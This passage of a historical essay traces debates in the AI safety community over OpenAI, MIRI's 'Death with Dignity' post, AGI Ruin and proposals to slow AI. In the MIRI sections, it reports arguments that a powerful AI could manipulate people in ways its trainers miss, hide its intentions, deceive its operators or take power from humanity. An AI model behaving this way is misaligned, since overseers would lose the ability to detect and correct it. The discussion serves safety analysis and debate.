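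Hoffman thought the second possibility more likely. He was wrong about this, since OpenAI's language models became a main route towards AGI, but his warning about a race has proved more accurate. He also reported discussing OpenAI with many people concerned about AI risk. They had often tried to make the best case for it, but none would say that they themselves thought OpenAI as first conceived was a good idea.

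One early reply was that safety-minded employees, and now Karnofsky's seat on the board, had already reduced the "Open" in OpenAI's name to a slogan. Hoffman answered that something was badly wrong if an organisation could promise the public something experts thought harmful and draw few public complaints. He put little trust in "winks by insiders" compared with institutional incentives. The reply may also have given the insiders too much credit for this change, because Sutskever wrote his email on openness before Karnofsky joined the board.

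Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher at OpenAI and Hoffman's former housemate, wrote the most substantial rebuttal. He agreed that OpenAI was not then investing much in alignment, and that each additional group generally makes coordination harder. But he thought a sufficiently well-intentioned group was nearly as likely to improve coordination as to damage it. He saw the real disagreement as whether OpenAI would be more committed than its rivals to making AI go well. He asked whether Hoffman, if he were in Musk's position and believed that Google and DeepMind were likely to act destructively, would really leave AI to them and hope for the best.

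On openness, Christiano argued that access to results published in 2017 would matter much less to who could compete later than access to hardware and researchers. He would have preferred OpenAI to describe its aims differently, but he thought critics should support the sensible reading of "open" and stop making people feel bad about "sloppy messaging in the past".

Christiano's question about Musk was the central one, but it also made the case for OpenAI depend on how its leaders would behave, which outsiders had no good way to check. Hoffman replied that OpenAI should first persuade Musk that its safety plan was more than "AI for everybody". Hoffman had far less access to the company than Musk did, and saw no reason to believe the more reassuring of two accounts just because he preferred it.

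Other commenters doubted that OpenAI was driving the race. Andrew Schreiber thought AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, mattered far more. Go is so important in China, Japan and Korea, he argued, that scientists and officials there would not accept another humiliation. Another critic noted that Google Brain, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu all had large research groups older than OpenAI. Hoffman conceded that he might have overestimated DeepMind. These replies are reasons to think OpenAI contributed less to the competition of 2017, but they predate its later work on language models.

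The comments on the LessWrong copy of *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* show how awkward the subject was. One reader thanked Hoffman for saying what "a lot of people were thinking privately", and suggested that Musk's high status made people uncomfortable correcting him. Another described an acquaintance in a leading machine learning group who was less worried about superintelligence than about "getting murdered by rationalists". This reader added that most researchers in the field regarded people who feared superintelligence as cranks. One commenter responded by urging readers to renounce violence, state their concerns openly and organise legitimate ways to fix the problem. Some of those who agreed with Hoffman knew that open criticism could strengthen a damaging reputation.

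### The questions of 2020 and 2021

In August 2020, Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, asked on LessWrong whether OpenAI's work would unintentionally increase existential risks from AI, meaning human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. One respondent was grateful that OpenAI gave Christiano and Chris Olah, who studied the inner workings of neural networks, more support and engineers than they would probably have had elsewhere. The respondent added that this view could easily change.

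A former MIRI employee replied that the word "increasing" needed a baseline. The employee gave MIRI as an example, since its effect on risk depends on whether it is compared with a world without any of its staff or one in which only the organisation collapses. The point is fair and applies equally to OpenAI, but it also made postponing judgement easy.

In October 2021, after Yudkowsky had used Twitter to denounce OpenAI's launch, another LessWrong user asked what to make of the company and whether it was wise to debate this in public. Lincoln Quirk, who ran his own company, opposed a public debate. He expected it to have no effect on OpenAI and to create the conditions for a culture war. He argued that the people debating did not know OpenAI's plans or incentives, so their proposals would probably be useless to it. Employees who felt attacked might cut off contact, and those with doubts might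 leave, which would make the remaining staff less willing to listen. He also thought that people who heard bad arguments would become more resistant to better ones later. He recommended private, one-to-one conversations instead.

Many people at OpenAI had come from the community, and Quirk wrote that it is hard to hear that "one of your friends is plotting against you". He believed that "OpenAI is sincerely trying to make the world a better place", and he had no settled opinion on whether its effect so far had been good or bad.

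Anna Salamon, a long-standing figure in the community, disagreed with him, though she had once shared his view. She had acted as if a "benevolent conspiracy" somewhere was working out which conversations would help and which would do harm, but she had come to believe in it less. She also argued that the community needed to reason in public because it had no private forum that spanned several organisations and kept a record of what people had said. Someone who had worked at OpenAI for more than five years agreed with her. The employee said the subject had made them "deeply uncomfortable and anxious countless times" and that newer colleagues were suffering in the same way, but thought the conversation was still worth having.

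At one point Quirk's comment had a negative score, and another user who disagreed with him complained that voters were hiding a substantive view. So the caution was real but no longer clearly the dominant opinion, at least among people who chose to take part. One reader asked why anyone should hesitate to debate OpenAI in public when they would happily debate Microsoft or the European Union. The only reason anyone gave in reply was that debating OpenAI was more likely to insult "individual people who matter".

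In a more confrontational EA Forum post the same year, one writer asked readers why they were not "freaking out" about OpenAI. The writer quoted Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, who had described the scientist Michael Nielsen's view that EA's concern about AI had helped create DeepMind and OpenAI. Berger did not endorse the claim but said he had not seen the movement grapple with it. The writer also noted that several leading safety researchers had left OpenAI.

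The author listed what a worried movement might do: stop funding OpenAI, stop advertising its non-safety jobs, organise Microsoft employees to withhold money and computing power, or get other AI organisations to refuse to hire people who stayed in non-safety roles after January 2022. The author did not advocate any of these steps but wanted to know why nobody else was advocating them.

One critic thought the post, and Yudkowsky's thread with it, would probably damage the cause of AI safety. The critic considered cooperation with OpenAI very valuable, and argued that a careless accusation could harm it as much as a careful one while achieving less. In the critic's view, potentially offensive comments therefore needed more research than usual, and the author should first have asked the departed researchers why they had left. The author spent about an hour looking for contact details, found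 five addresses and wrote to all of them. Other replies compared OpenAI with companies that were trying to build AGI and did no safety research, and someone pointed out that Jan Leike had joined OpenAI that year to run an alignment team.

Asking for evidence before proposing a boycott was reasonable, but OpenAI's present and former staff held much of that evidence. One former safety researcher, who had left for DeepMind in 2019, explained in the thread that people with inside experience and a negative impression felt "both constrained and conflicted" about speaking publicly. Requiring critics to know the facts therefore favoured OpenAI, because the people who knew them could not easily talk.

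### Jacob Hilton's defence from inside OpenAI

In August 2022, OpenAI researcher Jacob Hilton published *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* to supply some of the missing facts. Altman and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, reviewed a draft, though Hilton said the views were his own. He estimated that about 100 people worked on capabilities research, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy. He also wrote that most employees had not joined mainly to reduce existential risk from AI.

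He disputed the common belief that most of the alignment staff had left to found Anthropic. Four of the seven people on the main alignment team at the time of the split in late 2020 were still at OpenAI, and none was at Anthropic. His count left out Olah's interpretability group, which studied how models work internally, and he acknowledged that most of that research had stopped after the split.

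Hilton also denied that OpenAI's leaders dismissed existential risk or were unaware of the danger of racing. He cited the charter, in which the company promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. He thought much of the disagreement was empirical. OpenAI's leaders expected more gradual progress than its critics did, had more hope of solving alignment by experiment, and worried more about malicious users.

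Hilton's defence was qualified. He thought OpenAI should put more of its effort into alignment, and if forced to choose between faster and slower capabilities work, he guessed that he would choose slower. He wrote that the release of the language model GPT-3 had encouraged "somewhat of a competitive spirit" in the field. He thought OpenAI had not predicted this, although doing so would have been "challenging, but not impossible". Hilton, an OpenAI employee, had conceded part of what Hoffman had feared five years earlier, and had done so with the chief executive's knowledge.

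In March 2026 Hilton added a warning that many of the post's claims were no longer true and that he had abandoned many of its opinions. He now said that OpenAI and its leaders had a strong tendency to mislead. The warning weakens the parts of the defence that relied on what leaders had told their staff, though it does not prove that his figures for 2022 were wrong.

### Prudence, friendship and self-interest

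When Ngo reread Shimi's post in 2026, he found that he had strongly downvoted it, which counts for more than an ordinary downvote. He thinks he did so because he was "scared of the alignment community alienating OpenAI", as he writes in *What just happened?*, and he is horrified at how sycophantic he had been. He blames the wider silence on fear of criticising powerful people and on strong norms of charity, including treating opponents as mistaken rather than dishonest or self-serving.

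He is recalling his motive several years later, and he is now a severe critic of the labs, but the fear he describes matches what others wrote at the time. People had argued since 2016 that safety advocates needed to stay on good terms with AI researchers, and Quirk applied the same reasoning to OpenAI in 2021. This strategic view was sincere and had some basis, since many researchers felt contempt for AI safety. But the strategy depended on private influence, and Quirk gave no example of a decision at OpenAI that private persuasion had changed. Christiano's long reply to Hoffman showed that public criticism could get a serious answer from OpenAI's safety staff.

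One commenter on Hoffman's essay disclosed a friendship with Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI. The commenter had "outsourced" any opinion on AI risk to him and knew things through him that could not be shared. The disclosure was honest, but other readers could not examine the information behind the commenter's trust, which made the strategic view harder to test.

Self-interest is harder to find in writing, since few people would give it as their reason for keeping quiet. Sarah Constantin, another rationalist writer, came closest to describing it in her comments on the same essay. She thought people had strong incentives to believe that AI safety was much like ordinary machine learning, because they could then move between the two fields without hurting their careers. She called the idea "dangerously seductive". She also thought Open Philanthropy's grant looked like nepotism to outsiders.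 Her comments show that someone had noticed the incentive by 2017, but not how many people kept quiet because of it. The former OpenAI researcher who had moved to DeepMind is a clearer case, because he named his own conflict of interest as a reason for saying so little.

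## MIRI's "death with dignity" announcement of 2022

While others in the community argued about whether to criticise OpenAI, MIRI was losing confidence in its own research. On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a LessWrong post whose title announced a new "Death With Dignity" strategy for MIRI. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard, so people should aim to help it die with slightly more dignity. The title was a joke, but he meant nearly everything else. He admitted that MIRI had failed to solve alignment but did not say that it had helped to bring AGI nearer.

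### MIRI's research from 2017 to 2020

Engineers train modern AI systems by gradient descent, a procedure that adjusts billions of numbers in small steps until the system's outputs score well. Nobody can reliably tell from those numbers what the system is trying to do. In 2017 MIRI began a largely confidential research programme to find another way to build powerful AI, so that people could understand the systems well enough to align them. In December 2019 it reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results.

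A year later Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, gave up on the programme as his main work. He wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that it had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. He was unsure whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. Part of the problem was that MIRI was moving too slowly, since alignment researchers had to finish before someone else built AGI. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others moved on to new experiments. The leaders remained just as pessimistic about the approaches popular outside MIRI.

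Lack of money does not explain the failure. In 2020 MIRI received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy and about $2 million from other donors, and it felt secure enough to skip its usual winter fundraiser. It also kept publishing mathematical work on what agents are and how they reason, so Soares was not announcing the end of all its research. The main programme was confidential, so outsiders could not judge which of his three explanations was right.

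### The conversations of late 2021

MIRI's leaders then began to explain their pessimism in public. In early September 2021 Yudkowsky held an online chat with invited guests, most of them anonymous even to him, and MIRI published the transcript in November. When one guest asked how he would redeploy the field's researchers if he were its dictator, he said he did not know. He thought the situation looked "incredibly grim" and saw no way out "through hard work alone". He said people could only prepare for a "miracle", meaning some unforeseen way in which reality was easier than he believed. He already described this preparation as trying to die with more dignity.

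When asked whether the main obstacle was technical or social, Yudkowsky said it was technical. He expected the first group that built AGI to have a lead of three months to two years. To stop everyone else from building an unsafe AGI, the group would need an AI powerful enough to intervene forcefully in the world, and he thought aligning such an AI would take longer than the lead lasted. A guest objected that this sounded like a failure of coordination, since humanity could agree not to build AGI at all. Yudkowsky had written fiction about a world that shut down progress in computing, but he thought "Earth was never going to go down that route".

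He also briefly explained why he thought alignment was hard. Developers can train an AI not to manipulate people only when people can recognise the manipulation, which means training it while it is still fairly weak. A much stronger AI could invent methods that its trainers would not recognise. Yudkowsky expected the AI's general planning ability to carry over to new situations better than the specific rule against manipulation. If the first bad output killed the trainers, they could not correct the mistake.

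One guest thought that designers would notice such a fault earlier, in simpler systems. Yudkowsky answered that a sufficiently intelligent system would have reason to hide what it was doing. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who took part under his own name, proposed running only AI systems whose behaviour engineers had constrained by mathematical proof. Yudkowsky replied that engineers could prove facts about a system's arithmetic, but that those facts had no bearing on whether the system was trying to harm anyone.

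In the same chat, a guest suggested slowing AI down by stirring up public fear of AGI research. Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, asked, "What does it buy us?" He thought it might gain three months or two years but lose a great deal of goodwill, and he knew of no plan for using the time. Frightened governments might also decide that they had to build AGI first. Another guest replied that public hostility had probably delayed human genetic modification by much more than three months. Yudkowsky answered that the hostility had ruled out good uses along with bad ones and driven the science abroad. His worry about goodwill was close to the one that EA Forum members had raised in 2016. Still, he did not dismiss the idea entirely, and within two years MIRI was campaigning for a halt.

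He was still willing to work with the labs. He thought some of the leading people at DeepMind and Anthropic would rather coordinate than destroy the world, and he was interested in joining a sealed-off research group at either company, though he was warier of OpenAI. He described the time left before AGI as a common resource that AI researchers used up by publishing, which brought them status and higher pay. He wanted the labs to reward people who kept their discoveries secret. So by 2021 he had clearly explained how people shorten timelines, but he applied the explanation to the incentives of AI researchers and not to anything MIRI had done.

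MIRI published more conversations that winter, in which Yudkowsky debated Ngo, Christiano and other researchers at length. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022) closed the series a month before the April post. MIRI's leaders were unusually pessimistic for the field. In the LessWrong comments on *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, as the September chat was called there, one researcher objected that readers were getting a misleading picture of "prosaic alignment", which means aligning systems built with existing methods. According to this commenter, only Yudkowsky and some core MIRI staff thought it impossible. Every other researcher the commenter knew, including Evan Hubinger at MIRI, thought it was possible, though perhaps very hard.

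### The post and its measure of dignity

"MIRI didn't solve AGI alignment and at least knows that it didn't," Yudkowsky wrote near the beginning of the April post. He thought Christiano's proposals had no chance of working in time. He had more hope for Olah's interpretability research, but expected it to produce only a speculative warning that a system at DeepMind might be planning to deceive its operators. He predicted that the managers would ask what to do, nobody would know, and they would carry on because the evidence was uncertain and their competitors were close behind. If DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, he expected Facebook's AI laboratory to destroy the world about a year later.

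In the post, an action's "dignity" is the amount by which it improves humanity's log odds of survival, so working for dignity means working for survival. If *p* is the probability that humanity survives, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. With base-2 logarithms, each doubling of the odds adds one unit, called a bit.

Suppose a project raises the chance of survival from 1% to 2%. The odds go from 1:99 to 2:98, which is slightly more than double, so the project earns about 1.01 bits of dignity. A project that raises the chance from 50% to 51% takes the odds from 1:1 to about 1.04:1 and earns only 0.06 bits. Although both projects add one percentage point, the first earns about seventeen times as much dignity.

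Yudkowsky chose a log-odds scale because he thought humanity was near the bottom of an S-shaped curve, where effort barely changes the probability of success. The same effort would change it a great deal in the middle of the curve. He joked that doubling the chance of survival would take it "from 0% to 0%", which is hard to find motivating. In log odds, the curve becomes a straight line, and each doubling of the odds adds one bit. Getting from a 1% chance to an even chance takes about 6.6 bits, which many separate projects could contribute.

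*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" but in 80 seconds* explains that people tend to lose their motivation when they believe nothing they do can make survival likely. They could try to change their psychology, which is difficult, or become more hopeful, which may mean believing something false. Yudkowsky proposed changing the goal instead to improving the odds of survival, which a person can achieve even if humanity will probably still die.

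One commenter pointed out that people would make strange choices if they treated log odds as the ultimate goal. A gamble with an even chance of leaving humanity's survival probability at either 0.1% or 1% gives a 0.55% chance of survival overall, which is better than a guaranteed 0.5%. But the average log odds of the two outcomes correspond to a probability of only about 0.32%, so a person who maximised log odds would turn down the gamble. Such a person might even avoid learning useful facts, since learning them can also spread the probabilities out.

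A reply under the post compared the rule to sensible betting. Someone who expects many more chances to bet should not stake everything on a 51% chance of doubling the money, because a loss would rule out later bets. Similarly, people at the bottom of the curve who expect further opportunities should look for gains that build on one another. On this reading, people use log odds to choose the next step, but the final goal is still the probability of survival. This answers the objection, but it makes the measure a rule of thumb that is useful only while the chances are low and more opportunities remain.

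### Convenient assumptions and desperate acts

In much of the post, Yudkowsky warns about how people reason when they think they are losing. A person with a clever scheme may admit that it depends on an unlikely assumption, then adopt the assumption anyway because everyone dies if it is false. He thought that even if this argument were valid, a person could use it only once. In practice, people use it whenever they meet an unpleasant fact, and they do not keep count. Someone who makes three independent assumptions, each with a one-in-ten chance of being true, is planning for a world with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being real.

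Yudkowsky thought survivors, if there were any, would be people who had accepted their actual situation and kept improving their position until something unexpectedly went well. He thought this luck was unlikely to take the form any particular planner had bet on. He also expected plans in a new and hostile field to do worse than they looked on paper. If a plan's inventor gave it a 40% chance of working, Yudkowsky put the real chance at zero.

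Yudkowsky opposed desperate acts for similar reasons. He gave the example of robbing a bank to give the money to the poor, which does harm once you count the damage to trust and the chance of getting caught. He believed extreme and unethical plans to save the world would fail in the same way. "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure," he wrote. He also ruled out lying to keep people calm or to attract money, because good people who lie can no longer coordinate with one another.

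A commenter objected that Yudkowsky had simply assumed that no unethical plan could work. If such a plan improved the odds even slightly, the commenter argued, people should adopt it, because nothing matters more than humanity's survival. The reply was that people judge such small improvements badly, and often mistake a plan that lowers the odds for one that raises them. That is a reason to distrust desperate plans in general, though it doesn't prove that all of them would fail. Yudkowsky's case also depended on his pessimism, since he conceded that there might be more to argue about if breaking the rules would really save the world.

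### Which parts were a joke

The post ends with an imaginary reader asking whether it is an April Fool's joke. "Why, of course!" Yudkowsky answers, then tells the reader to decide by working out what is true. Many people could not tell whether the post was serious. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, wrote a clarification in the comments, which he said Yudkowsky and Soares had endorsed.

According to Bensinger, only the title and that last answer were jokes. The title was comical because neither a low estimate of humanity's chances nor a way of staying motivated is a strategy for an organisation. He said the rest honestly stated Yudkowsky's views, though not all of it was literal. "0%" did not mean exactly zero, and Bensinger would have been shocked if Yudkowsky had put the chance of success as low as one in a billion.

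He then went through what readers might think MIRI had announced. He confirmed that the largest group among its research leaders, weighted by their say in decisions, thought success very unlikely and would act accordingly. He denied that MIRI had given up on reducing the risk, that it would require its researchers to think in terms of "death with dignity", or that everyone on the research team put the chance of success below 5%.

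Bensinger based that last point on a survey he had run in May 2021. He had sent it to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI. Of the 44 who replied, five gave MIRI as their employer. In one question, he asked how likely it was that the future as a whole would be worth "drastically less than it could have been" because of "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended". The five from MIRI answered 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

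These figures cover any future that is far worse than it might have been, including ones that people survive, so they are not estimates of the chance of human extinction. They do support Bensinger's point, since three of the five respondents thought there was at least a 30% chance of avoiding such a future. But he had sent the survey to 17 people at MIRI, and the five who answered may not have been typical. MIRI's staff were still gloomier than the field, as the median answer was 70% at MIRI and 30% among all respondents. Bensinger had also overestimated how far others shared his concern. On a similar question about the risk from too little safety research, he had expected at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations to put the risk above 10%, but 11 of the 19 who answered did.

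The pessimism of MIRI's leaders was not new either. In 2014 Soares reportedly saw only a 5% chance that people would build adequate safeguards into advanced AI. Bensinger recalled that Soares's estimate rose above 10% after the cooperative spirit at the 2015 Puerto Rico conference impressed him, then fell again when the political situation worsened. This is some evidence that Soares, like Yudkowsky, saw a chance of cooperation in 2015, although Bensinger was reporting it secondhand seven years later.

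Bensinger's clarification did not satisfy the person he was replying to, who said that Yudkowsky had dismissed almost every approach to alignment without saying what other researchers should do instead, which made some of them feel "hung out to dry". Bensinger suggested clearer thinking, more open discussion of disagreements, new approaches to alignment and teams that could act quickly if a good idea appeared, but he did not suggest a campaign to stop the labs.

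### *AGI Ruin* and the replies

The April post assumed that alignment was nearly hopeless. *AGI ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), published on 5 June 2022, gave the argument for this in a long numbered list. Yudkowsky called it a "poorly organized list of individual rants" and published it because publishing nothing seemed slightly less dignified. He argued that the first attempt to align a dangerously powerful AI has to succeed, because there may be nobody left to make a second. He also argued that training on safe tasks would not reliably carry over to dangerous ones, and that people could not inspect a system well enough to check its intentions. He thought almost nobody in AI safety was making progress on these problems.

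Christiano, who had left OpenAI the year before, answered two weeks later with a list of agreements and disagreements. He accepted that AI systems might well take power from humanity, that they could become dangerous soon and without an agreed warning sign, and that many alignment projects avoided the main difficulties. But he thought Yudkowsky had confused the claim that developers must succeed on the first critical attempt, which may be true, with the claim that they can learn nothing useful from earlier experiments and failures, which does not follow. Christiano expected AI to contribute a great deal to research, including alignment research, before it could overpower people. He also thought Yudkowsky was much too confident about how abruptly AI's abilities would grow.

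They disagreed mainly about how much one can learn about stronger systems from weaker ones. Amodei and Steinhardt had asked Yudkowsky much the same question in 2013, and neither side had settled it by 2022.

Other critics accepted the grim outlook but disliked the slogan. Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, took an alternative from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly looks for the few cards that could still win the game, the "outs", and plays as if one of them will come. Ladish thought this was the same strategy as Yudkowsky's but kept the focus on winning. The phrase "dying with dignity" reminded him of terminally ill patients who had stopped fighting. He also reported that a leading alignment researcher had lost some motivation because of Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan would fail.

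Commenters on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* replied that a card player can count the outs, whereas nobody knows what could still prevent an AI disaster. People who thought they had found the only out might wreck others they hadn't noticed. One critic added that devising a plan that does enormous damage is far easier than devising one that solves the problem, so a few readers who drew the wrong lesson could cancel out the benefit. Ladish agreed that this danger was real but thought the bigger problem was that too few people were trying to make good plans at all. His phrase is more encouraging than "death with dignity", but it protects less against the convenient assumptions that worried Yudkowsky.

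Reactions to the April post varied widely. In one of the most popular of its more than 500 comments, a reader refused to adopt the slogan, whatever the odds, saying it amounted to giving up. Another reader said the post had moved them to tears. A third realised from the post that nobody knew what to do, and decided to work on alignment. A newcomer asked why everyone on the site agreed that humanity was doomed, and regular members answered that they did not agree.

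Karnofsky questioned the pessimism itself in *Success without dignity*, published the following year. He wrote that he had heard no decisive argument for doom and could at least imagine humanity surviving without handling AI at all well. He described how developers might get as far as building safe AI systems of roughly human ability, but admitted that many people would find this picture vague and wishful, and that they might be right.

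### What MIRI admitted

Yudkowsky did not regret MIRI's attempt. He argued that somebody had to make a serious effort on alignment, because otherwise people would have died wondering whether one would have succeeded. This is a reasonable defence of MIRI's research, but not of its other activities. In the April post, Yudkowsky presents DeepMind as the company most likely to destroy the world, but does not mention that he had introduced its founders to their first major investor.

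He did express two regrets. The first was that he had failed to teach some of his followers how to reason safely about consequences. He would have warned them not to try if he had known this earlier. The second was that he had spent years avoiding statements that might cause panic. This "hasn't particularly worked", so he now preferred to speak plainly. The second regret is a limited admission that he had been too cautious about saying in public how bad things were. It does not address whether drawing attention to AGI had encouraged people to build it.

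The omission is partly understandable. If the technical problem was nearly hopeless, a few extra years might have changed little, and in the September chat Yudkowsky had asked what the point of a delay would be if everyone died anyway. But in the same chat he had called the remaining time a common resource and complained that researchers were burning it. By that reasoning, it mattered whether MIRI had used up some of it too.

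Ngo's later criticism is about this gap. He wrote in *What just happened?* that the alignment community, despite its plan for differential progress, had "mostly pushed the world in the opposite direction", and that parts of it had gained a lot of power by doing so. If he is right, admitting that alignment remained unsolved leaves out the more serious failure, which is that the community made the problem more urgent.

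Some who replied to Ngo thought MIRI deserved less blame. One argued that its technical work had not made the situation significantly worse, but that Open Philanthropy's support for OpenAI had. Ngo largely agreed about the research. Another commenter asked how he was judging the counterfactual, since nobody knows how capabilities and alignment would have compared if no one had attempted alignment research in public. These replies make it harder to say how much harm MIRI did, but they don't justify leaving the question out of an account of its failure.

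In a follow-up to *What just happened?*, Ngo urged people to demand honest public conversations about what had happened and what should have happened. He wanted others' willingness to take part to guide whom people funded, worked for and associated with. Yudkowsky's April post would pass part of that test, because few leaders have described their own organisation's failure so bluntly. MIRI continued in the same direction in January 2024, saying that policy and communications would probably take priority over research from then on. This change of strategy still did not settle whether MIRI had helped to speed up AI.

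## The 2022 essays on why the community did not try to slow AI

Yudkowsky's April post assumed that nobody could stop the labs. Other people kept asking why a movement that feared extinction did so little to slow the companies it thought might cause it. Two essays addressed the question at length in 2022. Scott Alexander's *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, published in August, set out the reasons for leaving the labs alone. In December, Katja Grace (2022), who runs AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, disputed nearly all of them in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*.

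### Exxon and Greenpeace at the same parties

Alexander compared AI safety to an imaginary "fossil fuel community" that included both oil companies and environmental activists. Exxon would work on fossil fuel capabilities and Greenpeace on fossil fuel safety, and they would all go to the same parties. Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. He thought AI safety already worked like this. Two of the biggest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, and when people heard that a friend was going into capabilities research, they tended to get excited about the project.

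Alexander explained the friendliness by the companies' history. People worried about AI risk had started the leading labs and had given safety as their reason. Shane Legg of DeepMind had written his 2007 doctoral thesis on superintelligence. Alexander guessed that DeepMind had hoped to avoid a race by gathering the best researchers under careful leaders. He admitted that he had not worked out what OpenAI's founders were thinking, since their company had probably started a race. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI to set up a more careful company. By his account, most of the $580 million it had just raised came from rationalists and effective altruists who believed in its concern for safety. Besides failing to fight the companies, he wrote, people worried about AI "keep creating them and leading investment in them".

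This goes further than anything Yudkowsky had written that spring about the community's part in building the labs. But Alexander offered it as background to explain why so few people wanted a fight, and he did not ask whether anyone should be held responsible for it.

The comparison works only for people who already want delay. Alexander noted that staff at DeepMind and OpenAI probably saw building AI and aligning it as complementary, much as some engineers build aeroplanes and others keep them from crashing. Many people in AI safety believed instead that nobody knew how to align a superintelligence and that the best hope was to postpone it, so working to advance AI looked counterproductive to them.

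### Alexander's case for leaving the labs alone

Alexander's main argument was that a campaign to shame AI companies would do the most damage to those most likely to respond to it, which were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If their leaders relented or their employees quit, the lead would pass to companies such as Facebook and Salesforce, which cared less about safety. He asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to build it in 2044. He thought OpenAI would probably try whatever half-finished alignment methods existed by then, even if they took time and money, whereas Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg had called warnings about existential risk irresponsible.

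This is a reason against pressure only if OpenAI's extra care would reduce the danger by more than another four years of alignment research would. Alexander had made up the dates and knew that the answer depended on them. If the real choice was between 2030 and 2060, he wrote, thirty more years might transform the research and persuade even the sceptics. The argument also depends on the careful companies staying careful, and he doubted that they would. He thought Google was taking away DeepMind's independence and that Anthropic would probably end up building the thing it warned about.

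Government regulation could in principle bind the careless companies too. Alexander imagined a coalition of trade unions, civil libertarians, anti-tech conservatives and campaigners for fair algorithms to support it. He also imagined rules that let only three big companies research AGI, slowly, which those companies might welcome because the rules would shut out their competitors. He disliked the idea as "a sort-of-libertarian" but would have accepted it. He saw China as the largest obstacle because American rules had no force there, so he added a third possibility to his question, that China would build superintelligence in 2048. An agreement with China sounded very hard to him, but when he said so to AI policy specialists, they asked whether it was harder than solving alignment, and he conceded the point.

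Nobody ran the campaign he described in time to test whether Facebook would have taken over the lead. He now seems to have greatly overestimated the gap between America and China, since the best openly released Chinese models are only months behind the leading American ones. A slowdown in America alone would therefore gain less time than he supposed, which strengthens his objection to acting alone. The narrower gap also makes the agreement he found so hard to imagine more important to anyone who wants a delay.

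Alexander found the argument for turning on the AI companies "pretty slim" when weighed against the benefits of the safety community's alliance with them. The companies paid for safety teams that did good work, and gave them access to the latest models. If safety people tried to stop AI research, friendly researchers might turn hostile, as EA Forum members had warned in 2016. The labs might also agree to partial measures. One team was trying to get them to adopt a common policy on publishing dangerous results, and Hassabis sometimes said that he might slow DeepMind down when it got close to superintelligence.

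Alexander was more open than earlier defenders of the alliance about what the community was doing instead of trying to slow AI. Whenever he asked people in AI policy what the plan was, they told him that somebody else was probably working on it, or that it might be a secret. Anna Salamon had described the same faith in a hidden "benevolent conspiracy" a year earlier.

More people came to see the essay as a defence of the labs than Alexander wanted. In September he wrote that he had meant to survey other people's opinions, and that he was not sure Grace, who had criticised him in an interview, really disagreed with him. By March 2023 some people were citing him as an authority against slowing AI. In *Open Thread 268* he asked them to stop, writing, "I'm not against it." He explained that every few weeks someone had written an essay demanding a slowdown with no specifics, everyone had agreed,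 and nothing had happened, so he had tried to move the discussion on. The misreading was understandable, because the essay gave several reasons for keeping the alliance and almost none for ending it.

### Grace's complaint that nobody had considered it

Grace wrote about how little thought the community had given to slowing AI. In her experience, people who feared extinction from AI answered "of course not" when someone proposed slowing it down, and then avoided the topic. She acknowledged that she had seen only a small part of a large community. People discussed slowing AI at some later stage, and many tried not to speed it up themselves, but she seldom met anyone who thought about actively slowing it now.

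She illustrated the attitude with an imaginary conversation. Some people set out to design a godlike AI of perfect goodness and give up after fifteen years because it is too hard. When someone suggests stopping others from building the dangerous kind, they reply that this would mean coordinating a great many people, and that they are not delusional. The story resembles MIRI's history fairly closely. She argued that people had worked enormously hard to overcome the enormous difficulties of alignment, but treated any difficulty in slowing AI as a reason to drop the subject. She did not think it was obvious that slowing AI was the harder task.

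She thought part of the trouble was that people pictured either terrorism or a utopian world government. She listed many ordinary steps between those extremes. Researchers and investors could stop advancing AI and ask others to stop. Campaigners could negotiate with, pay or publicly criticise people who disagreed. Worried researchers could organise to refuse dangerous work, and labs could agree in advance on when they would pause. Governments could restrict the supply of computing power. Labs and journals could publish less, as the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues had arranged in the 1940s to keep nuclear research from helping Germany.

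Miles Brundage, a policy researcher at OpenAI, objected to this breadth. Commenting on *Katja Grace* (peterhartree, 2022), an EA Forum post that linked to the essay, he wrote that many of her examples were AI policy in general and that some were already happening. He wanted to reserve "slowing down AI" for reducing the rate at which AI's abilities improve, and he agreed that few people worked on that. The distinction matters because a lab can be more careful about releasing its systems without delaying the next one. Brundage thought labs could do much more of this without seriously harming their interests. This was a milder demand than most of Grace's readers took from her essay.

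### Valuable technologies that people held back

Grace also argued against the belief that nobody can stop a profitable technology. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Early recombinant DNA researchers organised a moratorium on their own experiments and then wrote guidelines for them. Countries have barely pursued human cloning or the genetic modification of people, even though they have no formal agreement against it and it might give them an advantage. Chinese authorities imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of human embryos that became babies.

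She argued that economic pressure is often weak even without opposition. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

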